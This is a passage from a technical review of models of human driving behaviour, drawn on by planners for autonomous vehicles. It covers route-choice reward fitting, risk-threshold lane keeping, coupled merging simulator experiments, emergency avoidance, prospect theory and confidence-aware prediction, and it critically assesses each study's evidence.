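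GPS records from ordinary days contain few changes of this kind, and the researcher rarely knows what each driver had heard about them. Tran and colleagues give the example of a traveller who avoids a toll road, perhaps to save money, to meet a school deadline or because they don't know the road exists, and a flexible enough reward can fit the choice whichever explanation is true. They find that evidence from actual interventions, such as new tolls or closures, is still limited. Route data can therefore show that the reward needs more features than travel time, but they can't yet show how much of the remaining error comes from poor information and how much from drivers who don't maximise. This is a practical case of the theoretical problem of separating a driver's reward from how they plan.

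### Why success with routes does not carry over to merging

A reward that describes a driver's choice of route well may describe their merging badly, even if their preferences are the same, because fast decisions depend more on perception and reaction time. A driver can think about a route for minutes before leaving and compare arrival times over months of commuting, but has perhaps a second to merge into a gap and has to judge the speed of the car behind from a glance in the mirror.

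The route studies also do not test whether a driver foresees how other drivers will react. In the route models, traffic appears only as an average travel time, which one driver's choice hardly affects, and a turn at a junction always leads to the same road. In a merge, however, the outcome depends on whether one particular person brakes, and that person may be reacting to the merging car.

Habit weakens the evidence further. If a commuter chose a route once and has not reconsidered it since, a hundred recorded trips may reflect only one decision. A model can predict all the later trips correctly without describing how the driver chose. A driver merging into traffic can't simply repeat the last merge, because the gaps and speeds are different every time.

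The fitted weights do not apply to other driving decisions either. The Pittsburgh weights measure how far a taxi driver will go to avoid a left turn, but not how large a gap in the oncoming traffic the driver needs to make one.

Route models can be useful even with error rates that would be unacceptable for predicting drivers in a merge. Yildirimoglu and Kahraman found that a model in which everyone takes the fastest route got most individual trips wrong, yet reproduced the overall pattern of traffic in Shenzhen fairly well. Errors about individuals partly cancel when a planner adds up thousands of trips. As with McFadden's forecasts for BART, accuracy about the total does not help a car that has to predict one driver.

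## Experiments on how people actually drive

Researchers cannot rerun recorded traffic with one thing changed, and the highD recordings normally show each driver only once. In an experiment, they can bring the same people back to the same situation ten times, make one side of the road more dangerous, or send a car into the driver's lane without warning. This lets researchers test separately whether drivers maximise reward, how consistent they are, and how well they foresee what others will do. The experiments below all took place in simulators or driving games, so a driver who crashed lost at most a little time or money.

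### Keeping within limits

Most drivers drift a little from the middle of their lane and correct the car when it gets too near an edge, which looks like satisficing. The psychologists Näätänen and Summala explained such behaviour with a *risk threshold*. In their theory, perceived risk is the probability a driver gives to an event, such as hitting a tree, multiplied by how bad the event would be. The driver does nothing about this risk until it passes a personal limit.

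Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, turned the theory into equations. A driver cannot be sure exactly where the car will be in the next few seconds, so they represent this uncertainty by a field that spreads out ahead of it. At a distance s along the car's predicted path and d to the side, the strength of the field is

z = p(s − vt)² · exp(−d²/2σ²)

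where v is the car's speed, t is how far ahead the driver looks (3.5 seconds) and p is a constant. At 20 metres per second, the field reaches 70 metres ahead, and halfway along it is a quarter as strong as at the car. The width σ grows with distance, mainly when the driver turns the wheel. Every point on the map also has a cost, which is 0 in the driver's own lane, 500 beyond the lane boundary and 2,500 where there is another car. Multiplying the field by the cost at each point and adding up the results gives the perceived risk, C.

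The modelled driver has a desired speed and a threshold for C. Below the threshold, the driver accelerates towards the desired speed and keeps the car parallel to the road. Above it, the driver looks for a steering angle that brings C back down to the threshold. If no angle does, the driver takes the one with the lowest risk and slows down. Kolekar and colleagues note that a driver who always steered to minimise risk would end up in the centre of the lane.

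The model was fitted to a 25-year-old man in a driving simulator, who completed ten drives in his normal style and ten faster ones. The model's speed and lane position mostly stayed within two standard deviations of his. The faster drives were reproduced by raising the threshold from 3,000 to 5,200, the desired speed from 21.6 to 26.0 metres per second, and the rate at which the modelled driver accelerates towards that speed.

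They then compared the model with published findings on seven kinds of situation: curves, lane widths, obstacles, parked cars beside the road, car following, overtaking and oncoming traffic. On wider lanes, for example, both people and the model drove faster and swerved more. The model also kept roughly the same time gap behind slower and faster cars, as people do, though its gap was longer than the average person's. These comparisons mostly concern the direction of an effect, not its size, and the parameters came from one person, so they are weak evidence of how well the model would predict a particular driver. It is still impressive that one set of parameters gave the right trends in situations not used to fit it.

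The model clearly fails in some situations. After overtaking, it moves back only far enough to bring the risk below the threshold, so it doesn't fully return to its own lane. At a junction it would speed up, because there is more open road. The first failure resembles one in the rebuilt version of Sadigh's model, in which nothing made the car move back to the right after passing a truck. Although this model satisfices and Sadigh's maximises, neither has a term for the rule that drivers should move back after overtaking.

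### A reward with a flat top

Satisficing in the lane may seem to refute the claim that drivers maximise a reward. But a driver would behave in almost the same way if they maximised

r = −w₁(v − v_d)² − w₂ · max(0, C − C_t)

where v_d is the desired speed, C_t is the risk threshold, and w₁ and w₂ are positive. The second feature is zero whenever the risk is below the threshold. If C is 500 in the middle of the lane and 2,500 half a metre to the left, a driver with a threshold of 3,000 gets the same reward in both places and has no reason to move back. If w₂ is large enough, the driver will not exceed the threshold for the sake of speed when they can avoid it. With a small added penalty for turning the wheel, the driver lets the car drift until the risk reaches the limit, then corrects it just enough.

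This reward is a weighted sum of features, so satisficing in the lane does not refute linearity either. It does count against a feature that peaks in the middle of the lane, such as Sadigh's. A peak of fixed width would pull drivers back to the middle equally hard in narrow and wide lanes. But Kolekar and colleagues cite a simulator study in which people swerved more as the lane widened from 2.5 to 3.6 metres, which suggests that the edges matter more than the middle.

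The flat reward is harder to fit than Sadigh's. Its threshold is inside a feature, so the modeller has to set it for each driver before estimating the weights. Levine and Koltun's approximation also fails where the reward is flat, because the formula takes the logarithm of the curvature, which is zero there. A penalty on steering would solve this, but the fit would then measure the driver's dislike of steering and not the risks they accept.

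Satisficing can also mean that a driver stops looking for better options after finding one that is good enough, which would be evidence against maximising. To test for this, a researcher could make the left half of a lane slightly smoother than the right and tell drivers about the difference. A maximiser who dislikes bumps at all would move left if the risk stayed below the threshold, while a driver who found the right half acceptable and had stopped looking would stay there. Drifting in an ordinary lane doesn't show which kind of driver someone is, because neither half is better.

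### The same two people, ten times over

*Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, by Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), put the same drivers in the same situation repeatedly. Nine pairs of people, averaging 25 years old, each controlled a car on one of two roads that merged into one. They saw the roads from above on separate screens, could not see or hear each other, and used only the accelerator and brake. Both cars began in a tunnel, where the drivers could watch but not act. Once both cars were out, the drivers had about 50 metres to settle who would go first.

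Drivers were told to keep to their starting speed but avoid a collision, and neither had right of way. A crash carried a 20-second penalty, longer than a whole trial. If neither driver did anything, the cars would always collide. The eleven starting conditions differed in how far ahead one car would be at the merge point (up to 4 metres, a little less than a car's length) and in whether one car was 0.8 metres per second faster. Each pair drove each condition ten times in random order, for 990 trials in all.

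When neither driver had an advantage, the left and right drivers went first about equally often. In the fitted regression, the left driver's chance of going first in this condition ranged only from 24% to 54% across pairs, so the same two people seem to have resolved the same conflict differently on different trials. Unless the options tied exactly in reward, a deterministic model could explain this only if something carried over between trials, such as the memory of having given way last time.

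In five of the other ten conditions, the same driver went first in every trial that did not end in a crash, across all nine pairs. Drivers were thus consistent when one of them had a clear advantage and inconsistent when they were evenly matched, as a noisily rational model predicts. The regression even has the same form as that model for two options. If we ignore a slight difference between the left and right drivers, the probability that a driver goes first is

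P = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.15h + 3.41q))

where h is how many metres ahead the driver would be at the merge point and q is how many metres per second faster they are. A driver 4 metres ahead at equal speed goes first with probability 0.99. If that driver is also 0.8 metres per second faster, the probability falls to 0.87. The faster driver is usually further back on leaving the tunnel, which may be why speed counts against going first.

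However, the formula describes the joint outcome of two drivers' actions, not either driver's choice, so its two numbers are not the weights of either driver's reward. Two drivers following a shared rule, such as "whoever is ahead goes first", would produce a similar pattern if they sometimes misjudged who was ahead.

Differences between drivers also persisted across conditions. *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour*, a second paper by Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), analyses the same trials and finds that some people consistently changed their speed very little while others changed it much more. This counts against giving every driver the same weights. It also shows how hard it is to infer a preference from one encounter, because a person who hardly brakes may be bold or may have a partner who always brakes first.

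### Corrections in steps

Drivers in the merging experiment held one acceleration for a while and then switched to another, so their speed, plotted against time, rose and fell in nearly straight lines. Siebinga and colleagues call this intermittent piecewise-constant control, and conclude that drivers do not continuously optimise their expected utility.

There is strong evidence that drivers do not recalculate the best action many times a second under a reward like Sadigh's. Because such a reward is smooth, the best acceleration would normally change gradually as two cars approach each other, and so would the driver's use of the pedals.

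This evidence is weaker against the idea that drivers maximise a reward at all. A driver who finds it tiring to move the pedal, or to think again about the situation, could get the highest reward by acting rarely. Suppose that the effort of each change of acceleration lowers the reward by 1 unit. If ten small corrections would raise the rest of the reward by 3 units and a single larger one would raise it by 2.5, the net result is −7 for the ten corrections and 1.5 for the single one, so the single correction is better. The experiment may also have encouraged this behaviour. The steering wheel vibrated only when people departed from their starting speed by more than a small amount, so the feedback gave them no reason to correct smaller departures.

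Intermittent control still matters for prediction, whatever its cause. If a self-driving car's model predicts that a person will respond smoothly to each small movement, it will miss the actual pattern of no response for a while and then a large one. If the model treats the pause as evidence that the person will not give way, the car may brake just as the person does.

### Two drivers who cannot read each other's plans

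Sadigh's planner assumes that the human knows the car's plan and treats it as settled. In the merging experiment, neither driver knew the other's plan and neither had been told to follow. Siebinga and colleagues measured how long the drivers took to reach speeds that, if held, would avoid a collision. The median time was longest when the drivers were evenly matched, and shortest when one was ahead and both had the same speed. If each driver had known from the start what the other would do, evenly matched drivers would not have needed longer.

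In 28 of the 990 trials, the negotiation failed and the cars collided. Every condition had at least one collision, and five occurred in the 90 evenly matched trials. Most of the collisions happened 4 to 6 seconds after the cars left the tunnel, so a lack of time to react does not fully explain them.

Siebinga and colleagues then built a model that does not assume foresight. Each modelled driver has a plan for their own car and a *belief* about the other car, a set of probabilities for where it will be at several future moments. The driver forms this belief from the other car's position, speed and acceleration, and is less certain if that car has behaved inconsistently. The perceived risk is the probability that the two cars will overlap if the driver keeps to the plan.

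Each driver has two risk thresholds. When the risk passes the upper one, the driver makes a new plan. When it has stayed below the lower one for some time, the driver returns to normal driving. An extra term shifts the thresholds according to custom, so that a driver following another car has more reason to act than the one in front. A driver can influence the other by slowing down or speeding up, because this changes the other's belief.

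Suppose a driver plans to hold their speed and estimates a 30% probability of a collision. If their upper threshold is 40%, they do nothing. The other car then speeds up, and the probability drops to 5%. If it had slowed down instead, the probability might have risen to 50%, and the first driver would have made a new plan. By changing speed, the second driver therefore also signals to the first.

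The simulated drivers had 29 collisions in 990 trials, compared with 28 for the human drivers, and changed their speed in similar straight-line patterns. The model also reproduced well the differences between drivers in how much they accelerated or braked. But Siebinga and colleagues fitted each person's thresholds to the same trials used to judge the model, so the close match partly reflects the fitting and does not yet show that the model can predict new drivers or new situations.

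In one condition, one simulated driver came to a complete stop in two of ten trials. It had accelerated, then changed strategy when the other driver had already begun to brake. People had similar misunderstandings but never stopped completely. A difference in starting speed had opposite effects on how strongly people and simulated drivers acted, which Siebinga and colleagues can only partly explain.

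They say that their model does not assume that people are rational. The modelled drivers still maximise when they plan, choosing the plan that best combines comfort and speed, but they plan rarely and with uncertain beliefs. The experiment therefore supports dropping the assumptions of continuous optimisation and perfect foresight, but leaves open whether people maximise a reward when they do choose. The task involved two cars and no steering, and Siebinga calls the extension to more vehicles and full control a major open challenge.

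### A car in the wrong lane

An emergency is a harder test of foresight, because the driver must act before it is clear what the other car will do. In *Looking for an out*, Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025) put 64 British drivers aged 22 to 82 in a wide-screen simulator and told them to drive at 40 miles per hour. After about 13 minutes of ordinary traffic, an oncoming car drifted over the centre line. If the driver did nothing, the cars would collide 5.15 seconds later. Each person experienced this only once, so nobody could learn to expect it.

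The oncoming car followed one of three paths. British traffic keeps left, so the driver had the kerb on the left and the centre of the road on the right.

| Path of the oncoming car | Way out | Avoided a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed the driver's lane towards the kerb | Steer right, behind it | 19 of 21 |
| Stayed near the centre of the road | Steer slightly left | 20 of 21 |
| Came straight down the middle of the driver's lane | Steer right without braking | 3 of 22 |

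The time available was the same in all three cases. A driver with perfect foresight would have known where the third car was going and could have steered right around it. Most people failed, and two of the three who succeeded then ran over the edge of the road while correcting their course.

People's actions also varied much more in the third case. About equal numbers began by braking, by steering left and by steering right, and many who had steered left then changed their minds. In the first case, all but one steered right at some point. Noisily rational drivers would show a similar pattern. But each person drove only once, so the variation may instead reflect different beliefs about where the oncoming car would go.

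Some earlier researchers called it irrational to steer in the direction the other car was moving, because this often led to a crash. Johnson and colleagues object that this judges the choice with hindsight. Suppose steering left avoids a collision if the oncoming car returns to its own lane, and steering right avoids one if it does not. A driver who thinks the car has a 60% chance of returning does better to steer left, even though this leads to a crash if the car keeps coming. An analyst who assumed the driver had perfect foresight would have to conclude from such a crash that the driver did not mind crashing.

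To measure what drivers could have known, Johnson and colleagues calculated every position each car could reach over the next 4 seconds, then removed the driver's positions that the other car might also reach. When the oncoming car crossed towards the kerb or stayed near the centre, the safe area disappeared and later reappeared. It never reappeared in their example of the car coming straight down the lane. This pattern fits the results well, but it depends on assumptions about what the driver believes. For example, when the car stays near the centre, the safe area reappears early only if the driver trusts the car not to swerve further towards the kerb.

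The reachable area can explain why people failed even if they were maximising reward. If no action was certain to be safe, a sensible driver could choose the most promising one and still crash. The results are strong evidence against a planner that relies on a person's best response to its exact path. People usually first braked or steered 3.5 to 4 seconds after the oncoming car began to drift, which left them less than 2 seconds to avoid a crash. The simulator was fairly basic and nobody was in danger, so the exact times and success rates could differ on a real road.

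### Caution without a crash

Some experiments support the idea that people weigh costs against each other. In *The Tuning of Human Motor Response to Risk*, Dunning, Ghoreyshi and colleagues (2015) had twelve people steer a car down a winding two-lane road by tilting a tablet. The car went fastest inside a lane, slowed to half speed on the centre line and almost stopped on the grass. Random sideways jolts made the car harder to control on some trials. People could earn up to 100 points per trial for speed, and their pay depended on their score.

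In some trials, water replaced the grass on one or both sides, and drivers lost 500 points if they fell in. With water on both sides, people drove closer to the centre line, on average 21% of the way from the centre of the road to its edge, compared with 34% when both sides had grass. They also took longer, averaging 30.3 seconds per trial instead of 26.7. When only one side had water, they spent around 90% or more of their time in the lane furthest from it. They ran onto the grass in more than twice as many trials as when there was no water, accepting more of these small penalties to avoid the large one.

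Drivers kept away from the water although only one of them ever fell in. At the two lowest levels of jolting, nobody had left the road when it was lined with grass. They must therefore have anticipated the danger rather than learned from mistakes, which fits a driver who plans ahead.

Dunning and colleagues go further and argue that the errors people had experienced gave them no reason to move away from the edge, so the drivers either chose badly or overestimated the danger. But the drivers' caution may have been quite reasonable, because each person had completed at most twelve trials with grass at those two levels of jolting. If the true chance of leaving the road were 5% per trial, a person would still get through twelve trials without doing so more than half the time. Even a 1% chance of losing 500 points is an average loss of 5 points, so it would be worth giving up a few points of speed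 to avoid it.

The game also shows how uncertainty changes the effect of a flat reward. Speed was the same everywhere inside a lane, so in principle every position in it was equally good. But a jolt could push a car off the road if it was near the edge, so the middle was safer, and people moved towards the centre line as the jolts grew stronger. A driver could therefore seem to prefer a particular position in the lane when they only want to avoid the edges.

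A driver with a risk threshold would also keep away from the water, because its higher cost would push the perceived risk over the threshold sooner. Kolekar and colleagues compared their own model with these results, among others, and it moves away from parked cars in a similar way. The experiment supports the idea that drivers look ahead and act cautiously, but it cannot show whether they seek the lowest expected cost or only an acceptable one. It also cannot show how close people came to the best possible driving, because Dunning and colleagues did not calculate it.

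### Signs of planning in the brain

It is often impossible to tell from behaviour alone whether a driver is planning or reacting to what is in front of them. *Characterizing Human Feedback-Based Control in Naturalistic Driving Interactions via Gaussian Process Regression* (DiPirro, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) describes 170 people who met in pairs at a junction without signs in virtual reality. The paper models each driver with a feedback rule that calculates acceleration and turning from the cars' current positions, and tests whether a linear rule is enough. Even if a linear rule fit perfectly, the drivers could still be maximising a reward, because the best possible driving follows such a rule when a car's motion is linear and the driver's penalties are squared distances and squared control inputs.

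*A framework for evaluating human driver models using neuroimaging* (Strong, Stocking and colleagues, 2024) looks for additional evidence in brain activity. Two people drove a taxi through a virtual city while lying in a scanner, one for 180 minutes and the other for 110. The researchers compared three models of how the drivers followed other cars. Two, the optimal velocity model and the intelligent driver model, are formulas based on the cars' current speeds and the gap between them. The third plans ahead by minimising the sum of penalties for being closer than a safe distance, driving at the wrong speed, and accelerating or braking.

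The planning model is close to a linear reward with three features. Its closeness penalty is zero when the gap exceeds the safe distance, which grows with speed. The model therefore has the same kind of flat region that could explain satisficing. The modelled driver assumes that the car ahead will keep its current acceleration.

The planning model had no clear advantage over the intelligent driver model in predicting behaviour. For one driver, the typical error in the car's predicted position over 4-second stretches was about 3.6 metres with the planning model and 3.7 metres with the intelligent driver model. For the other driver, it was about 6.6 metres with both. Over longer stretches, the planning model did worse for the first driver and slightly better for the second.

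Strong and colleagues tested how well the quantities that each model calculates at every moment predicted activity across the brain. They also included 34 other sets of features, such as movement in the scene and progress along the route, to avoid attributing to a driver model any activity that these could explain. In both people, the planning model explained considerably more of the activity in data held back for testing, especially in regions involved in attention, eye movement and movement planning.

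Two people is a small sample, although the long recordings make each person's result more reliable. The larger problem is that the planning model supplied about ten times as many features as the other models, because it calculates the gap, speeds and penalties at every step of its horizon. Testing on new data guards against features that fit only by chance, but the planning model still benefits from having many versions of the gap and speed, some of which may happen to resemble what the brain responds to.

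The planning model also forecasts the traffic and then picks the action with the lowest cost, while the reactive models do neither. A driver who forecasts the gap and brakes only when it will become too small would need the forecast but not the optimisation. A better comparison would give the reactive formulas the same forecasts and about the same number of features, without any optimisation. If the planning model still matched the brain better, this would be much stronger evidence that drivers search for the best action.

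## Rival models of the driver, compared on the same data

Each rival model drops one or two assumptions of the rational linear-reward model and keeps the rest. A fair test would run both models on the same recordings, change only the disputed assumptions and account for the rival's extra parameters. Few studies come close to this, and several compare the rival with a weak baseline or test it on behaviour simulated with the rival itself.

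### Too many ways to do the same thing

The noisily rational model drops the claim that drivers always take the best action, and it predicted taxi routes and roundabout merges better than models without noise. But the probabilities it assigns depend on how many options there are. Bobu and colleagues give the example of two equally good paths round an obstacle, one on each side, each with a probability of 0.5. If two more paths are added on the right that barely differ from the existing one, each of the four has a probability of 0.25. The chance of going left has halved, although the left-hand path is the same. Drivers have many such near-identical options because steering and braking vary continuously, so the model assigns more probability to a manoeuvre with room for many slight variations than to one that has to fit through a narrow gap.

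Their correction, LESS (Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections), divides each option's weight by the number of options like it:

p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / ∫ s(ξ, ξ̄) dξ̄

Here ξ is a trajectory, R is its reward, and s measures how similar its features are to those of another trajectory, ξ̄. Similarity decreases as the features differ more, following a bell curve whose width the method estimates from a sample of trajectories.

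In an earlier example, a driver had three equally good ways of following the truck and one way of passing it, and followed with probability 0.68 even though passing was better. If the three ways of following have identical features, LESS divides the weight of each by three. Following then has a total weight of 0.333 against 0.468 for passing, so the driver passes with probability 0.58, the same as with only two options. If each way of following is half as similar to each of the others as it is to itself, LESS divides each weight by two, and the probability of passing is 0.48.

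Bobu and colleagues tested the two formulas by asking people online to choose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. With one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. Another group saw the same grid with two extra paths on the right, and 41% of them went left. For this second group, the standard formula predicted 23% and LESS predicted 47.5%. The group had only 37 people, so the true share could plausibly be from 25% to 56%. That range includes the LESS prediction and narrowly excludes the standard one.

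In this test, the features identified which paths were alike. A modeller of real driving has to find such features. Two ways round a parked car may have the same length, speed and clearance. If those are the only features, LESS treats passing on the left and passing on the right as the same option. It therefore also needs features that distinguish the options, such as the side on which the car passes, even when drivers don't care about them. In simulations where the analyst lacked some of these features, LESS still inferred the reward better than the standard formula did, but the simulations also used LESS to generate the simulated people's choices.

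The correction also affects how much an analyst learns from a recording. If a driver's path has many near-copies with almost the same reward, the standard formula gives it a low probability under any weights, so the analyst learns little from that path and too much from an unusual one. Bobu and colleagues checked this with twelve people who guided a robot arm. With few sampled trajectories, the LESS estimates usually depended less than the standard formula's on which trajectories were in the sample. On one task, the difference disappeared at 300 samples.

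They did not test LESS on driving. The nearest equivalent is Wu and colleagues' resampling of roundabout drives, which had mixed results.

### A car that notices when its model is failing

A noisily rational model normally has a fixed noise level. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, let it change during an encounter. They multiply the reward by a number β:

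P(u) = exp(βQ(u)) / Σ exp(βQ(ũ))

where Q(u) is the total reward still available to the person after action u, and the sum runs over every possible action ũ. When β is zero, all actions are equally likely, and when it is very large, the person almost always takes the best one. Researchers usually call β the rationality coefficient. Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its own model, because a person who seems irrational may be reacting to something that the model leaves out. In their example, someone walking across a room steps around spilt coffee that a small flying robot doesn't know about.

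The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates these probabilities after every action. It also gradually moves them back towards equality, so older observations count for less. When low values of β become more likely, the predicted positions spread out and the robot leaves more room. It accepts only plans with a predicted collision probability of at most 1%.

Suppose a self-driving car assigns equal probability to β = 0 and β = 10 for the driver behind the truck. That driver changes lane with probability 0.5 if β is 0 and 0.97 if it is 10. If the driver follows the truck instead, the probability that β is 10 falls from 0.5 to 0.06, and the car's predicted probability of a lane change falls from 0.73 to 0.53. If the driver changes lane as expected, the probability that β is 10 rises only to 0.66, a much smaller change than the fall after the unexpected choice.

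The car also has to recognise that its model is failing quickly enough to react. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (2021) calculates the shortest time in which a robot could become 90% sure that its model doesn't explain what a person is doing. In the truck example, seeing the driver follow the truck once is enough, since it makes β = 0 about 94% likely. But if the two candidate values were 0 and 1, the driver would have to follow the truck twelve times in a row, because vague predictions are hard to contradict. Bajcsy (2022), in *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, finds minimum times of 0.9 to 2.72 seconds for a person walking through a bookstore, depending on where the person starts. A car at 30 metres per second covers 27 to 82 metres in that time. The figures for drivers would be different, but a delay of this size would take up much of the time available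 for a merge.

If β, the planner's confidence in its model, falls to zero, the planner assigns the same probability to the driver swerving into a barrier as to staying in lane. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) therefore keeps β above a positive minimum, which the designer chooses according to how wide a range of behaviour the robot should guard against. Another method in Bajcsy's thesis uses the model only to rule out very unlikely actions, and guards against all the others equally.

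*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) adds a second unknown, how the human and the robot influence each other. A traditional safety monitor keeps the car out of every position from which the other driver could force a collision. At a roundabout, this can make the car give up a merge even though the other driver is making room. The paper's monitor shrinks the forbidden region while the driver behaves as a game-theoretic model predicts, and restores it when the driver stops doing so. In a simulated encounter that Bajcsy describes, the car crashed when its monitor couldn't detect that the driver wasn't behaving as predicted. On real traffic data, the full monitor was less conservative than traditional methods. This result shows that even an imperfect driver model can be useful, but not that this model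 predicts better than another, because the traditional methods don't model the driver's intentions.

Estimating β helps the car gauge how reliable its prediction is, but does not make the prediction more accurate. When confidence is low, the car can allow for the chance that the driver will not change lane, but it cannot predict what the driver will do instead. Extra caution is also easier for Fisac and colleagues' slow-flying robot, which can keep its distance, than for a car halfway through a merge, which may cause a collision by braking.

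### Misjudging the odds

Noise can't explain a steady preference for the worse option. Prospect theory, a model of choice from behavioural economics, can explain some such preferences. It assumes that people distort both rewards and probabilities. A gain R feels like R^α, and a probability p counts as

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When α and γ are both 1, there is no distortion. Losses have their own exponent and a multiplier, λ, which is above 1 for people who mind losing more than they enjoy winning. Sun, Zhan and colleagues fitted this model to drivers entering a roundabout and found an α of 0.98 and a γ of 0.67 (*Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, 2019). With that γ, a 5% probability counts as about 12%, and an 80% probability as about 66%.

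Suppose a driver at a roundabout can wait for an approaching car to pass, for a certain reward of 10, or pull out in front of it. Pulling out is worth 13 if the other car makes room, which happens 80% of the time, and 0 if it doesn't. The average reward for pulling out is 10.4, so a driver who maximises expected reward pulls out. With Sun and colleagues' fitted values, the driver values waiting at 9.6 and pulling out at only 0.66 × 12.4 = 8.2, and so waits. (The odds and the ratio of the rewards come from a choice in *When Humans Aren't Optimal* between a certain $100 and an 80% chance of $130, where people tend to take the certain money.)

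A single choice like this doesn't refute the idea that drivers maximise expected reward, because their reward may be a curved function of these numbers. If it were the square root, waiting would be worth 3.16 and pulling out would be worth 2.88 on average.

A second choice can distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose there is a 75% chance of a queue just beyond the entrance, in which case the driver gains nothing either way. Waiting then gives a reward of 10 with probability 25%, and pulling out gives 13 with probability 20%. Both chances of a gain are a quarter of what they were, so anyone who maximises an expected reward must make the same choice as before, however the reward is curved. The prospect-theory driver switches to pulling out, valuing it at 3.2 and waiting at 2.8. Neither of the driving studies described below offered people such a pair of choices.

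*When Humans Aren't Optimal* asked thirty people online to imagine approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light would mean a $500 ticket, and stopping would mean a late-return fine. The chance of the light turning red was either 95% or 5%. Most people preferred to stop in both cases, although stopping was the worse choice at 5%.

The paper measures error as the logarithm of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and actual choices. This error averaged −5.7 for the prospect-theory model and −3.3 for the noisily rational one. If these are natural logarithms, the prospect-theory model's typical divergence was about eleven times smaller. All of the improvement came from the case where the light rarely turned red. In other questions, where one option had a much higher expected reward, people chose it 93% of the time, so the bias seems to matter mainly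 when the options have similar expected rewards.

The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the prospect-theory model has five more parameters and includes the noisily rational model as a special case. The paper also seems to score both models on the answers used to fit them. A simpler explanation may be that people dislike running red lights, whatever the fine, and so would stop at a 5% risk without misjudging anything. The study can't rule this out, because it assumes that people care only about the fines.

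The same paper tested whether a better model of people helps a robot. Ten people stacked cups with a robot arm, choosing between a safe tower worth 20 points and an unstable one worth 105 points that collapsed 80% of the time. People chose the safe tower in 75% of trials, although its expected value was slightly lower (20 points against 21). They finished sooner when the robot used the prospect-theory model, because the robot got in their way less often. The driving part of the paper did not include an equivalent test with a car that planned around people.

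Sun and colleagues used 67 recorded encounters between a car entering a roundabout and a car already on it. They first used Levine and Koltun's method to fit a linear reward with four features (speed, acceleration, jerk and safety), and then fitted α and γ to the drivers' decisions to go or wait. Their model therefore keeps the linear reward and drops only the assumption that drivers weigh risk accurately.

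Sun and colleagues' model predicted 95.45% of decisions correctly, compared with 81.82% for a rule based on which car would reach the crossing point first. These percentages match 21 and 18 correct predictions out of 22, so the difference may be three decisions. More importantly, Sun and colleagues did not test their model with α and γ fixed at 1, so the gain could come entirely from the linear reward, which the simple rule lacks.

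The fitted γ is also hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues fixed the noise level of the final choice, so γ may partly compensate for an error in that level. Their printed formula seems to attach the two probabilities to the wrong outcomes. When the probabilities are undistorted, it multiplies the reward for the other car giving way by the probability that the car doesn't. This is probably a misprint, but if the program had the same error, γ would not measure how drivers perceive risk.

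### Drivers who plan less

The rational driver considers everything on the road and plans over a fixed horizon. In models based on *resource rationality*, people instead maximise reward within the limits of their time and attention.

Ozkan and Ma (2022), in *Inverse Resource Rational Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Model*, let the planning horizon vary. One person followed another car in a simulator through nine traffic scenarios, thirty times each. For every 12-second stretch, Ozkan and Ma fitted a linear cost with horizons of 2, 3 and 4 seconds, and kept the horizon that gave predicted features closest to the real ones. To predict new drives, the model draws a horizon and a set of weights at random from the fitted ones.

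With a varying horizon, the model's root-mean-square error on the test drives was 1.28 metres per second for speed and 0.51 metres per second squared for acceleration. Ozkan and Ma report no such figures for a fixed horizon, so the study doesn't show that varying the horizon helps. The best horizon differed between scenarios, which they see as evidence that drivers' mental resources change over time. But choosing the best of three horizons for each stretch would improve the fit even if the driver always looked equally far ahead. A horizon of 4 seconds also couldn't explain why one driver joined a slow left lane to avoid a distant truck, because that choice required looking more than 11.6 seconds ahead.

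Attention can be limited as well as foresight. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who plans as if only some of the objects on the road existed. Each set of objects C has a value:

value of C = V(C) − number of objects in C

V(C) is the reward the driver would earn on the actual road by following the plan that would be best if the road contained only the objects in C. The driver is more likely to choose sets with a high value, but may also have a bias towards noticing or ignoring certain things, such as ice. A driver overtaking on a highway gains from attending to a car in the passing lane, because ignoring it could lead to a crash, but not from attending to a car parked at the roadside, which doesn't change the best plan.

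Suppose the driver behind the truck may or may not check for the car coming up on the left. With a closeness weight of −1, passing is better whether or not the driver checks, so checking is wasted effort. With a weight of −2, a driver who checks will stay behind the truck, for a reward of −1.20, and one who doesn't will pull out, for an actual reward of −1.36. If the effort of checking outweighs the 0.16 gain, even this cautious driver will pull out without looking. An analyst who assumes full attention would then conclude that the closeness weight is at most 1.68 in size, and would underestimate how much the driver minds being close. Sadigh's model of a distracted driver also fails to separate inattention from minding closeness less, because it represents inattention as a low weight.

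Banerjee and colleagues show that changing the reward can't always make up for leaving attention out of a driver model. They simulated a driver biased towards ignoring ice on a small grid with cones, parked cars and ice patches. They fitted an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning model, which could add a bonus for driving on ice between cones, change the discount factor and add two kinds of noise. Its simulated drives were more erratic than the original driver's and sometimes missed the goal. The original driver crossed two of the ice patches about equally often, while the fitted model crossed one and largely avoided the other.

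This proves that the problem can arise, but not that it is common, because Banerjee and colleagues chose a scene in which it did. In a larger test, they placed 215 simulated drivers in ten real traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. Their method recovered the drivers' attention biases from 12 minutes of simulated driving per driver. Every simulated driver attended to only one other vehicle throughout each scene. Banerjee and colleagues have not yet tested the method on human driving.

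Unlike the models so far, *drift-diffusion models* predict how long a driver will take to decide as well as what the driver will do. They assume that evidence for each option builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold and the driver acts. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) reports that such models can reproduce the full spread of drivers' response times, as well as the average, when they decide whether to accept a gap. This is useful for setting how long an automated car should wait before predicting that the other driver won't go.

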